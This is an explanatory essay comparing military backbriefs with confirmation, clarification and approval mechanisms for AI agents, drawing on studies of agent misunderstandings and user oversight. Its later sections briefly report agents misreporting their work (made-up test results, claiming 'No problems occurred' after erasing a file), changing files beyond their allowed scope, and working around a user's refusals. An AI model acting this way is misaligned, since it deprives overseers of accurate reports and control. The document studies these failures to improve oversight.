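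The lower figure may be too strict, because an order that leaves the method open should allow decisions that differ from the commander's but still serve his purpose. If the three "right lines" decisions count as matches but the three lucky ones do not, the rate is 14 in 32, or 44%. The sample is also small. For 11 matches in 32, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 53%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the decisions came from only four battalions.

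The result still matters because the company commanders had already given backbriefs, and their plans had satisfied the battalion commanders or at least had not stopped the exercise. Yet 15 of the 32 later decisions (47%) did not match by the battalion commanders' count, and 21 (66%) did not match by the stricter count. A backbrief about the expected battle evidently does not guarantee good decisions in an unexpected one. But every company commander gave a backbrief, so the study cannot show whether the match rate would have been lower without one.

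The battalion commanders were also lenient, accepting six of the 21 decisions (29%) that were mismatches by the stricter count. Air traffic controllers who whisper "close enough" after a faulty readback make a similar judgement. In both settings, researchers and the people responsible for the outcome may reasonably disagree about what counts as an error.

Company commanders whose decisions matched usually began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the battalion's intent, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those whose decisions did not match generally did not mention the intent. Some stuck to the original plan or waited for more information. One chose to move his unit although there was not enough time, which would have left its flank open to attack. Some battalion and company commanders also disagreed about the meaning of standard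 terms such as "delay".

A backbrief could expose a disagreement about what "delay" means or an impossible timetable. It is less likely to reveal that someone will freeze when information is missing, because the operation as planned on paper has no missing information. The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had worked for them longer showed no clear advantage.

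Shattuck and Woods suggest checking whether subordinates understand the commander's intent by asking how they would apply it in hypothetical situations. A battalion can turn their experiment into training. Its executive officer writes three to five unexpected events, and the commander and each subordinate separately explain on video how they would respond. They then watch the recordings together and discuss where their reasoning differed. Recording the answers separately prevents subordinates from simply agreeing with the commander.

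There is almost no direct evidence that confirmation briefs, backbriefs or rehearsals reduce errors in execution. Most published support consists of doctrine and trainers' observations. Whitworth and Hone (2007), in *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*, proposed a method and experimental plan for measuring how well intent passes down a chain of command. Researchers could also repeat the 2000 study with two groups, one giving backbriefs and the other spending the same time rereading the order. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in matches from 34% to 54%, they would need about 96 decisions in each group, or 12 battalions of the size studied, assuming the decisions were independent.

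### Time, rank and recitation

Commanders who skip these checks usually do so to save time. By a US Army rule of thumb, a commander uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to subordinates. With 12 hours before an operation, each company commander would have eight hours. If four of them give 20-minute backbriefs in one meeting, each loses 80 minutes, or a sixth of that time. If they meet the commander separately, each loses only 20 minutes, but they don't hear each other's plans.

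A rehearsal can require much more time and effort. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes six techniques, from a full-dress rehearsal with every soldier to a conversation over maps or radio. The full-dress rehearsal gives the most detailed understanding but usually takes the longest, and a large gathering may attract the enemy's attention. The Center's *Rehearsal Scripts* notes that subordinates also need time to finish their own plans first.

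The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment rehearses even when planning time is short. Fawley reports that it conducts more than 24 rehearsals a year and never goes without one, though close to the enemy it may gather only the commanders and a few staff officers around a map in a garage. Judging from his experience as a commander rather than from measurements, he considers the rehearsal the most important part of preparation because it can compensate for a rushed order. The US Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* recommends that units also save time by practising standard manoeuvres in advance, so that the commander can name a familiar "play" instead of explaining every movement.

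Rank can weaken the check even when there is enough time. A company commander who thinks the plan is unworkable may still present it confidently, especially in front of her peers. The naval briefing behind SBAR gave a junior officer a set place for a recommendation, but a backbrief has no such place unless the commander creates one. Asking "Do you understand?" invites a yes, but in Fawley's rehearsals the commander asks questions such as "How long will it take?", which a subordinate can answer with a fact that exposes the problem without openly criticizing a superior.

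Subordinates can also recite the plan without testing it. In a report on training exercises, the Center for Army Lessons Learned found that rehearsals of artillery support usually consisted of checking a target list and reciting the brigade's plan. The target observers did not announce where they would be, what event would make them call for fire or what they would say. In a later report, the center described many such rehearsals as "nothing more than a backbrief".

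According to a newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centres used a backbrief as their only rehearsal. The figure does not measure how those units performed. The newsletter also used "backbrief" in two senses, so some of the units may only have repeated the order.

An officer who served as the senior artillery trainer at the National Training Center offers a more sympathetic explanation in an article carried by Magzter. Everyone must understand the plan before they can rehearse it, he writes, and few units have enough time to reach that point. Rehearsing a poorly understood plan wastes time, so a backbrief is then the better choice. He argues that units should schedule a backbrief instead of discovering halfway through a rehearsal that they need one.

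## Restating, asking and planning before an AI agent acts

People who give tasks to AI agents usually describe the result they want and leave the method open, as a battalion commander does with a company. The agent may then take dozens of actions before anyone checks its work. The case for having it restate the instruction first depends on four claims: misunderstood instructions cause a substantial share of failures, a restatement would expose the misunderstanding, the person would notice it, and the agent would then do what it had said. Studies from 2025 and 2026, which bear mainly on the first two claims, suggest that misunderstandings matter a great deal in some kinds of work and little in others, and that agents often don't notice when an instruction is unclear.

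### Errors of interpretation

A language model receives a typed instruction exactly as the person typed it, so the errors that readback catches best on the radio, such as static turning "fifteen" into "fifty", hardly arise. These errors return when people speak to an agent. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that failed to recognize the intended recipient of a message because of pronunciation.

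Most of the misunderstandings in a study of 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews had nothing to do with sound. One agent took "spreadsheet" to mean a survey and produced a questionnaire. Another read the brand name Yidiandian, which means "a little bit" in Chinese, as an ordinary phrase.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can depart from what the user wanted. It can choose the wrong tool, as when a user asks it to request $30 from Daniel and it sends him money instead. It can choose the right tool but enter the wrong value, such as $300. Or it can settle on one reading of an underspecified instruction, meaning one that leaves open several actions the user would not regard as equivalent. For example, an agent told to "handle" a payment request might pay it when the user would have declined.

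An agent could repeat "request $30 from Daniel" perfectly and still make either of the first two mistakes. The user could catch the mistake only by seeing the action the agent was about to take.

### How many failures come from unclear instructions

The best figures from everyday use come from *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025). Four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for a week and gave it 638 different requests, 576 of which the websites allowed. Of these, 19% were underspecified. In 13%, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one without offering a choice. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several equally priced products without mentioning that they differed in flavour and ratings.

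The agent failed to finish 16% of the possible tasks, for reasons such as complicated menus. Unclear requests were therefore at least as common as trouble with the websites. But the sample was only four people, who could not easily see the alternatives on the screen. The agent also ran by default on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much missing information matters by rewriting reports of software faults to leave out one to three kinds of information, such as the error message or the expected behaviour. On 700 of these tasks, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full report to 23.7% with the shortened one. The missing information therefore accounted for about a quarter of the agent's failures on the shortened reports (20.1 of 76.3 percentage points). Perfect confirmation would not have prevented the other three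 quarters.

Missing information explained a much smaller share of failures in customer service. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks. An agent built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of tasks from vague instructions and only 18% when it had the customer's full intent, so missing information explained about 3% of its failures.

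A weak agent can fail in many ways besides misunderstanding its instructions. Once an agent can carry out most tasks it understands, misunderstandings will make up a larger share of its remaining failures, even if they become no more frequent. The τ-bench results fit this explanation, since the stronger agents generally gained more from asking questions.

These experiments measure the harm from gaps that researchers created, not how often users leave such gaps. She and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 took an action that conflicted with the user's intent in 148 of 182 runs, but they had chosen tasks that lacked necessary information.

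### Whether agents notice

An agent that recognizes an unclear instruction can ask about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deep research agents do this. These agents search for sources over many steps and write a long answer with citations.

Wen and colleagues first studied what real users leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used one of the agents for two weeks and reworded their questions when the answers disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the original. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period or population, and less often a technical term or a preference about the answer. The figure covers only questions that needed rewording, so it does not show how many questions were unclear to begin with.

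Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and graded the answers against what the complete questions asked for. They also sorted the agents' behaviour into "ask", "assume" (the agent states an assumption and carries on) and "unaware" (it shows no sign of noticing the gap). The table gives results for questions from one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of information removed wherever they appeared.

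| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, stripped question | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because nobody could have guessed everything that the researchers removed. GPT-5.4's score may also have fallen partly because it sensibly asked questions instead of answering. If each of those responses scored zero, they would account for more than a quarter of its loss. But scores also fell when the researchers removed only the scope. DR Tulu then averaged 0.62, asked no questions, and showed no sign of noticing the omission in 93% of cases.

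The resulting answers can look sound. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the tonsillectomy from the question, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Across the study, the cited sources supported the agents' claims about as often as before. A user checking the citations would have found nothing wrong, because the agent had given a well-supported answer to a different question.

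Agents that act on accounts and files have the same weakness. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, for instance because a necessary detail is missing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On pairs where the instruction could refer to more than one action, no model exceeded 53.3%. Stronger models have appeared since, and half of the tasks were deliberately flawed, so these results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

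Seven models noticed too late that the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, and pointed this out only after they had cancelled the flight. By then, even a clear question may not help the traveller, who has already lost the seat.

### Five replies to "clean up the old files"

Suppose Maya runs a design office and tells an agent to "clean up the old files" in a shared folder. She wants it to delete drafts that a final version has replaced. The agent takes "old" to mean files that nobody has opened for a year, including the signed lease on the office.

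| Reply | What the agent says | What Maya can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Clean up the old files." | Nothing about what "old" means to the agent |
| Paraphrase | "I'll tidy away the outdated files." | Almost nothing, because "outdated" is just as vague |
| List of assumptions | "I'm assuming that 'old' means unopened for a year and 'clean up' means delete." | The agent has the wrong files in mind |
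| Clarifying question | "Do you mean files nobody has opened for a year, or drafts with a final version?" | The agent is unsure, and she can tell it which she meant |
| Plan | "I'll permanently delete 212 files unopened since December 2025, including Lease_signed.pdf." | The agent has the wrong files in mind, and she would lose the lease |

Like the readback at Haneda, the repetition doesn't reveal a misunderstanding, because an agent with the right files in mind would say the same words. It could help if she had typed the wrong folder name, but she can already check her own message on the screen.

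A paraphrase can reveal a misunderstanding when the agent has mistaken one thing for another. The user who wanted a spreadsheet would have noticed the mistake on reading "I'll make a survey." In this case, the paraphrase only replaces "old" with a synonym.

An agent can list only the assumptions it recognizes it is making. It might tell Maya that it will include subfolders, and she might agree, but it might never mention how it interpreted "old". Clarifying questions have the same weakness. If the agent asks about subfolders and Maya answers, both may become more confident even though they still understand "old" differently.

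The plan can expose the error even if the agent never considered another meaning. To write it, the agent has to turn "old" into a rule and apply it to real files, and Maya can compare the result with what she wants. Like a backbrief, the plan shows the chosen method as well as the goal. The agent can prepare it safely because listing files doesn't change them.

A plan can still be too vague. Maya would learn no more from "First I'll identify the old files, then I'll remove them" than she did from the repetition. A useful plan specifies which files the agent will act on, what it will do to them and whether she can undo it. With 212 files, she would probably need a summary and a few striking examples, and the agent might not choose the lease as an example.

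### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of voice assistants have long distinguished explicit from implicit confirmation. If someone says "Set an alarm for six", an assistant using explicit confirmation asks "Six in the morning?" and waits for an answer. One using implicit confirmation says "Alarm set for six in the morning" and carries on unless the user objects.

Implicit confirmation saves time when the assistant is right. It suits alarms because the user has hours to correct a mistake. Explicit confirmation makes more sense when the assistant is unsure of what it heard, or when an error would be expensive, as with a purchase.

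The research agents that stated an assumption and carried on were confirming implicitly. In three of the four conditions Wen and colleagues compared, their answers lost more quality than those of agents that noticed nothing. This does not show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may have noticed mainly the gaps that were hardest to fill. The comparison also does not test confirmation, since the user had no chance to correct the assumption before the agent finished.

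In the formula for the share of misunderstandings caught, explicit confirmation raises *c*, the probability that the correction arrives before the action. With implicit confirmation, *c* depends on how quickly the user reads and how quickly the agent works. An agent can give the user more time to correct it by choosing a reversible action. If it moved Maya's files to a holding folder for 30 days, it could tell her what it had done and continue, because she could still recover the lease.

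Confirming an instruction at the start also misses choices that appear later. The shopper who asked for the cheapest sparkling water had given a clear instruction, and the tie for cheapest appeared only after the agent had searched. Peng and colleagues therefore built Morae, an agent that pauses when it reaches such a choice. In a study, ten blind or low-vision participants completed more tasks with Morae than with other agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and made choices that better matched their preferences.

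### How much a question is worth

An agent that asked about everything would be little use, so researchers have looked for a way to measure what a question contributes. Deng and colleagues use expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal:

expected information gain = *H*(goal) − average *H*(goal, given the answer)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that Maya means files unopened for a year and a 30% chance that she means replaced drafts. Its uncertainty is then

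*H* = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

If the agent asks the user which meaning she intends and she answers reliably, no uncertainty remains, so the agent gains 0.88 bits of information. If she misreads the question and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the gain falls to about 0.46 bits. The agent learns nothing by repeating "clean up the old files" back to her, because she would say yes whichever meaning she had in mind.

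When an instruction has only two possible meanings, asking Maya to confirm an assumption works as well as asking her to choose. If she says that "old" does not mean unopened for a year, she must mean the drafts. With four equally likely meanings, her answer to a question that lists all four provides 2 bits of information, while a yes or no about one of them provides 0.81.

The calculation relies on the agent's own estimate of the probabilities. If the agent is 99% sure of the wrong meaning, it will expect a question to yield only about 0.08 bits of information and will probably not ask. This is the strongest reason to show the user a plan as well. The user knows what they meant, so they can catch an error that the agent considers almost impossible.

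Information gain also doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. A simple rule is for the agent to ask when the probability of being wrong, multiplied by the time a mistake would waste, exceeds the time needed to answer. Suppose an answer takes Maya 30 seconds. If replacing a deleted lease would take her five hours, the agent should ask even when the chance of deleting it is only 1 in 500. If she could undo the mistake in a minute, the agent should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

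The agents Liu and colleagues tested did not seem to weigh consequences in this way. They correctly held back in 58.5% of defective tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only called for information.

### Teaching agents when and what to ask

Deng and colleagues used information gain as a training reward. After a model asked a question and a simulated user answered, the researchers measured how much the answer had raised the probability the model assigned to the true goal. A question that drew out useful information received a positive reward, a distracting one could receive a negative reward, and asking nothing received zero.

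The researchers paired the trained questioner with five different agents. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger but untrained model asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell to 23.0%. The test had only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the average airline gain of 5.4 percentage points amounts to about three tasks per agent. When the researchers forced more questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

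Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, scores each question by comparing a model's confidence in the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

information gain = log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of 0.42. A fixed copy of the model does the scoring, so the standard doesn't shift as the agent learns.

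The agent would learn little about when to ask from this reward alone, because a conversation without a question receives no score. The method therefore adds a bonus or penalty based on whether the dataset labels the user's request as ambiguous.

| User's request | Agent asks | Agent answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

One test used questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" for a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. An agent that was only prompted to clarify asked "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the agent gave a wrong total. The trained agent asked "Which period are you asking about?", learned that the user meant 2019, and answered correctly. All results below use the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and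 measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose whether to ask | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity bonus | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |

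The comparison with prompting overstates how much the questions contributed, because training also made the model better at reading the tables. Without either extra reward, the trained model scored 0.68, so the two rewards together added about 0.11.

The trained agent would also ask many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would seek clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be needless. A readback monitor raises many false alarms for the same reason, since correct readbacks far outnumber wrong ones. A needless question about a table takes only a few seconds to answer, but users who face many of them may stop reading carefully.

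### Asking for what the user knows

An agent may ask for the right missing information and still not get it because the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied this problem in software work, where an agent may want details of a program's internal state that the person who reported the fault has never seen. Their analysis of the 700 tasks suggested that error messages and similar evidence of the failure mattered most to success, although the ranking was uncertain. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for important information that the user could plausibly supply. A simulated user answered the questions using the full report.

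| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information. It solved only three more tasks out of 250 than GPT-5, so its clearer advantage is that it asked about 40% fewer questions. The full report contained the answer to only about 37% of the questions from either model. When the researchers trained CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, it solved 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions.

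### Better prompts and separate checks

In the table of CIGAsk results, the model with a choice asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. That was a small model with a general instruction, so the result doesn't show that prompting can't work. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, got better results from a more specific prompt. At each step, the agent rates its confidence in its next action and, separately, how much of the user's goal is still unspecified. If the second rating passes a threshold, the software makes the agent ask.

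The two kinds of doubt call for different responses. An agent looking for a particular shirt among hundreds of similar ones should search more carefully, but an agent told only to "find me a shirt" should ask about size and colour. Across five models, including GPT-5.1, the new prompt scored on average 73% higher than a prompt with a single confidence rating on simulated household tasks, half of them underspecified. The score measured both whether agents asked when necessary and whether they stayed silent otherwise. Careful prompting can therefore improve an agent's judgement about when to ask, though the method depends on the agent noticing its own uncertainty.

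She and colleagues reduce that dependence with a separate check, ProvenanceGuard. Before the agent changes anything, the software asks a language model whether the user's request supports more than one action. The software doesn't tell the model which action the agent proposed, so the model is less likely to invent a justification for it. If several actions fit, the software blocks the agent and can ask the user to clarify.

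On the tasks with missing information, the check missed 2.1% of the runs that contained an unjustified action, while a model that only judged whether each action was acceptable missed 44.3%. On a set of office tasks, the check missed 18.7% of such runs and interrupted 13.0% of the runs in which the agent was doing what the user had asked.

### Evidence on restating an instruction

None of these studies had an agent restate an instruction in different ways and wait for the requester's approval each time. The closest evidence comes from CIGAsk without the ambiguity bonus. About twice as many of its clarification attempts failed as with the bonus. A common failure was restating the user's request instead of asking a question, and the simulated user then supplied little new information.

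That result fits the calculation that repetition gains nothing, but it is weak evidence about people. The simulated user was a language model that answered questions, whereas a person who read "You want the operating loss carryforward amount" might add "for 2019" without being asked. The agent also restated the words of the request, not its own interpretation, so the result has little bearing on a list of assumptions or a concrete plan.

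Simulated users can consult a complete description of the goal and do not get tired or annoyed, so testing with them may make the other methods look better than they are. Maya may not have decided what counts as old until she sees the list of files. The list could then help her more than a question would, but she might also approve it without noticing the lease.

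## Whether confirmation with an AI agent catches the error

A user can approve an agent's list of files to delete even when it includes a signed lease they meant to keep. Showing a plan prevents a mistake only if the user notices the error and the agent then does what the user approved. User studies give little reason to rely on users noticing errors or agents following approved plans, at least with the prompts and plans that people have mostly seen so far.

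### Whether people notice a flawed plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people delegated six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, to an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent worked in a simulation and wrote a numbered plan for each task. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct result. About half could edit the plan, and about half could check each action as the agent carried it out.

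Three of the six plans contained flaws. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted both the flawed and the sound ones about 87% of the time, so their approval was almost no help in telling whether a plan was good.

However, some of the flaws were hard to recognize as mistakes. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, although the software could perform only one action at a time. A tutorial had explained this rule, but anyone who read the plan as ordinary English would have seen both transactions in it. The credit card plan also counted as flawed, yet the agent reached the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. People would probably notice a plain misunderstanding, such as the wrong payee, more than 13% of the time.

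Editing raised the currency plan's average quality from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The sound plans started with perfect scores, so any change in their scores had to be a decline. But letting participants edit the plan also reduced the success rate in an alarm-setting task with automatic execution, from 95% to 75%.

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied plans that GPT-5.1 made for a pair of robot arms. Each of 35 participants did a tabletop task, such as setting the table, with three versions of the software. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one let the participant inspect and edit every step. Participants felt more in control with the editable plan than with the hidden one, and found the robot's behaviour more transparent. They did not succeed significantly more often, and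 they found the editable plan more demanding than the view-only one.

All three versions included a simulation of what the robot would do, so the study doesn't show that previews are useless. Even participants with no written plan could watch the simulated robot put the cup in the wrong place. But the study gives reason not to judge a confirmation step by how much control people feel it gives them.

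### Why approval becomes a habit

Many agents ask for permission one action at a time. Wang, Li and Tian found these approval prompts in 15 of 21 production agent systems (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). They note that a single request to a coding agent can trigger dozens of prompts.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful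 over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share who have become less careful is probably higher.

About 77% of them said they still looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it fails when a harmful action looks routine.

Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 93% if 93% of the actions were fine. A study by Yan, which they also cite, is more telling. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions, perhaps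 because most of the rules they chose told the agent to ask.

The habit forms because nearly everything users check is correct, which is also why controllers miss wrong readbacks. Suppose that one prompt in 200 concerns a harmful action and that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A careful user would spend 33 minutes reading for each harmful action that came up. If the user recognized only 30% of harmful actions, stopping one would take nearly two hours of reading.

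Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the confirmation prompt had not made clear what the action would do. A few involved both.

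So in most of these cases nobody reviewed the action. The reports can't show how much riskier it is to turn prompts off, because people seldom report days when nothing went wrong. But they do show why reading a prompt may not be enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever that script contains. Like the readback at Haneda, the prompt repeats the command exactly but omits the information needed to catch an error.

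### From the approved plan to the action

An AI agent can have a good plan and still get the wrong result. In the Plan-Then-Execute study, 717 tasks had a plan with the top rating, and 235 of them (33%) still ended with the wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but entered a wrong value, such as a wrong date. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce an action the software could carry out.

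The 33% comes mostly from one task, planning a trip to Japan, which accounted for about 86% of the failures among participants who could not edit the plan. By contrast, the fully automatic agent succeeded in at least 95% of attempts to set the alarms or book the flights. The trip plan was correct, but one of its steps was to select an itinerary, and the agent often selected one that didn't match the request. Approving a plan doesn't prevent errors in the choices it leaves to the agent.

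Checking each action helped with the trip because participants could then see which itinerary the agent had picked, but success rose only from 6% to 23%.

The 33% is weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old and a newer model would probably enter fewer wrong values. Choices that appear after approval will remain a problem for longer, since they arise from the task as well as the model. The shopper who asked Morae for the cheapest sparkling water had the same problem.

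Practitioners using newer agents also report that the agents' actions do not always match what they approved. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. Another refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, while debugging. The agent stopped asking and tried a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach complied with the refusals.

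If Maya answers only "no" when asked to approve a command that would delete the lease, the agent could reasonably conclude that she objects to that command, to losing the lease, or to deleting anything at all. She can remove the doubt by saying "Don't delete signed documents by any method."

### Approval tied to the effect

European rules for remote payments address a similar problem by requiring the code that authorizes a payment to be linked to the amount and payee shown to the customer. Changing either one makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the idea to agents. In its design, software that the agent cannot alter writes the approval prompt from the actual call, meaning the tool and the values the agent is about to use. The software stores that call and, after approval, runs only the stored version.

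With this design, an agent could describe Maya's job as "tidying the folder", but the prompt would still show the words "permanently delete" and the file names. If the agent changed the list of files afterwards, it would need a new approval.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the prompts on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful actions when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the text generated from the call. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The experiment shows that the accurate prompt contained the necessary information, but no people took part, so it didn't test whether a tired user would read it.

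Even when the user sees the exact call, it may not be clear what the call will do, as with the "setup.py" prompt. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent run a command but keeps its changes separate from the real files. The user sees a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted, and then accepts or discards the changes. The list records what the command did, unlike a plan, which is the agent's prediction, and in this way it resembles the display of a crew's selected altitude.

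The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly caused damage, for example by deleting source files during a style check. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected the changes and reversed them in 8. It accepted the damage in the other three, in one case because it treated the deletion of the source folder as a normal part of deployment. The changes still needed a person's approval, but the researchers did not test whether people would have rejected them.

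YoloFS also asked for permission less often, 0.4 times per task on 112 routine file tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. It can ask less because most file changes can be undone until the user accepts them. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS can ask before the agent opens a protected file. It cannot undo an email or a payment.

### Reports of completion

When an agent reports that a task is done, the report is only as good as the agent's knowledge of what it did, as with Ortiz's report that the valve was closed. Zhong and colleagues collected incident reports of harm caused by agents. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm, and 11% gave a false account, for instance by making up test results. One agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Because something had gone wrong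 in all of these cases, they do not show how often completion reports are false in general.

Software can supply part of the report without relying on the model. Joshi (2026), a developer describing his own agent software in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, argues that the program should record why each piece of work ended and tell the user whenever it did not finish normally. His program failed one of his tests by displaying and storing a cut-off reply as if it were complete. This helps with interrupted work, but an agent can also finish normally and deliver the wrong thing.

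People often miss errors in an AI agent's finished work. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge finished jobs, such as screening applicants' CVs or sorting customer reviews. Every job contained an error. Participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%, 95% confidence interval 13% to 53%) when they had only the chat interface and the output, and in 15 of 23 (65%, interval 43% to 84%) when they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps.

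Participants who looked only at the output caught the error in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, one marked as a fit, and assumed the job was done. Participants who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, caught the error in 17 of 23 sessions. More suspicious people may also be more likely to compare sources, so comparing may not explain all of the difference.

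| Source of the error | Correct with chat only | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt did not match the user's goal | 5 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| The agent did not follow the prompt | 2 of 11 | 5 of 12 |

The diagram helped most when the prompt was wrong. In one of these jobs, the prompt left out a third spreadsheet, and participants could see that the diagram had two branches instead of three. The diagram helped less when the agent had accepted a fictional place as being in Europe, because the steps looked normal and only the content was wrong.

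Wu and colleagues did not include any correct jobs, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore cannot show how many false alarms the diagram would cause.

### When a confirmation is worth its cost

The rule given earlier for clarifying questions assumed that the user's answer would settle the matter. With an approval prompt, the user may miss the error. If the agent has misread the instruction with probability *p*, the user notices with probability *n*, the mistake would cost *L* minutes and the prompt takes *t* minutes, then the prompt pays for itself when

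*p* × *n* × *L* > *t*

Suppose the agent misreads 2% of Maya's cleanup requests and each approval prompt takes her one minute. She needs five minutes to put back files it wrongly moves to a holding folder and five hours to replace files it permanently deletes. The table gives the expected time she loses per request, including the prompt. For the chance that she notices a misreading, it uses 13% from Plan-Then-Execute and 30% and 65% from the study of finished work. None of these rates comes from approval prompts, so they are only plausible low, middle and high values.

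| Action | No prompt | Prompt, 13% noticed | Prompt, 30% noticed | Prompt, 65% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a holding folder | 0.1 min | 1.1 min | 1.1 min | 1.0 min |
| Delete permanently | 6.0 min | 6.2 min | 5.2 min | 3.1 min |

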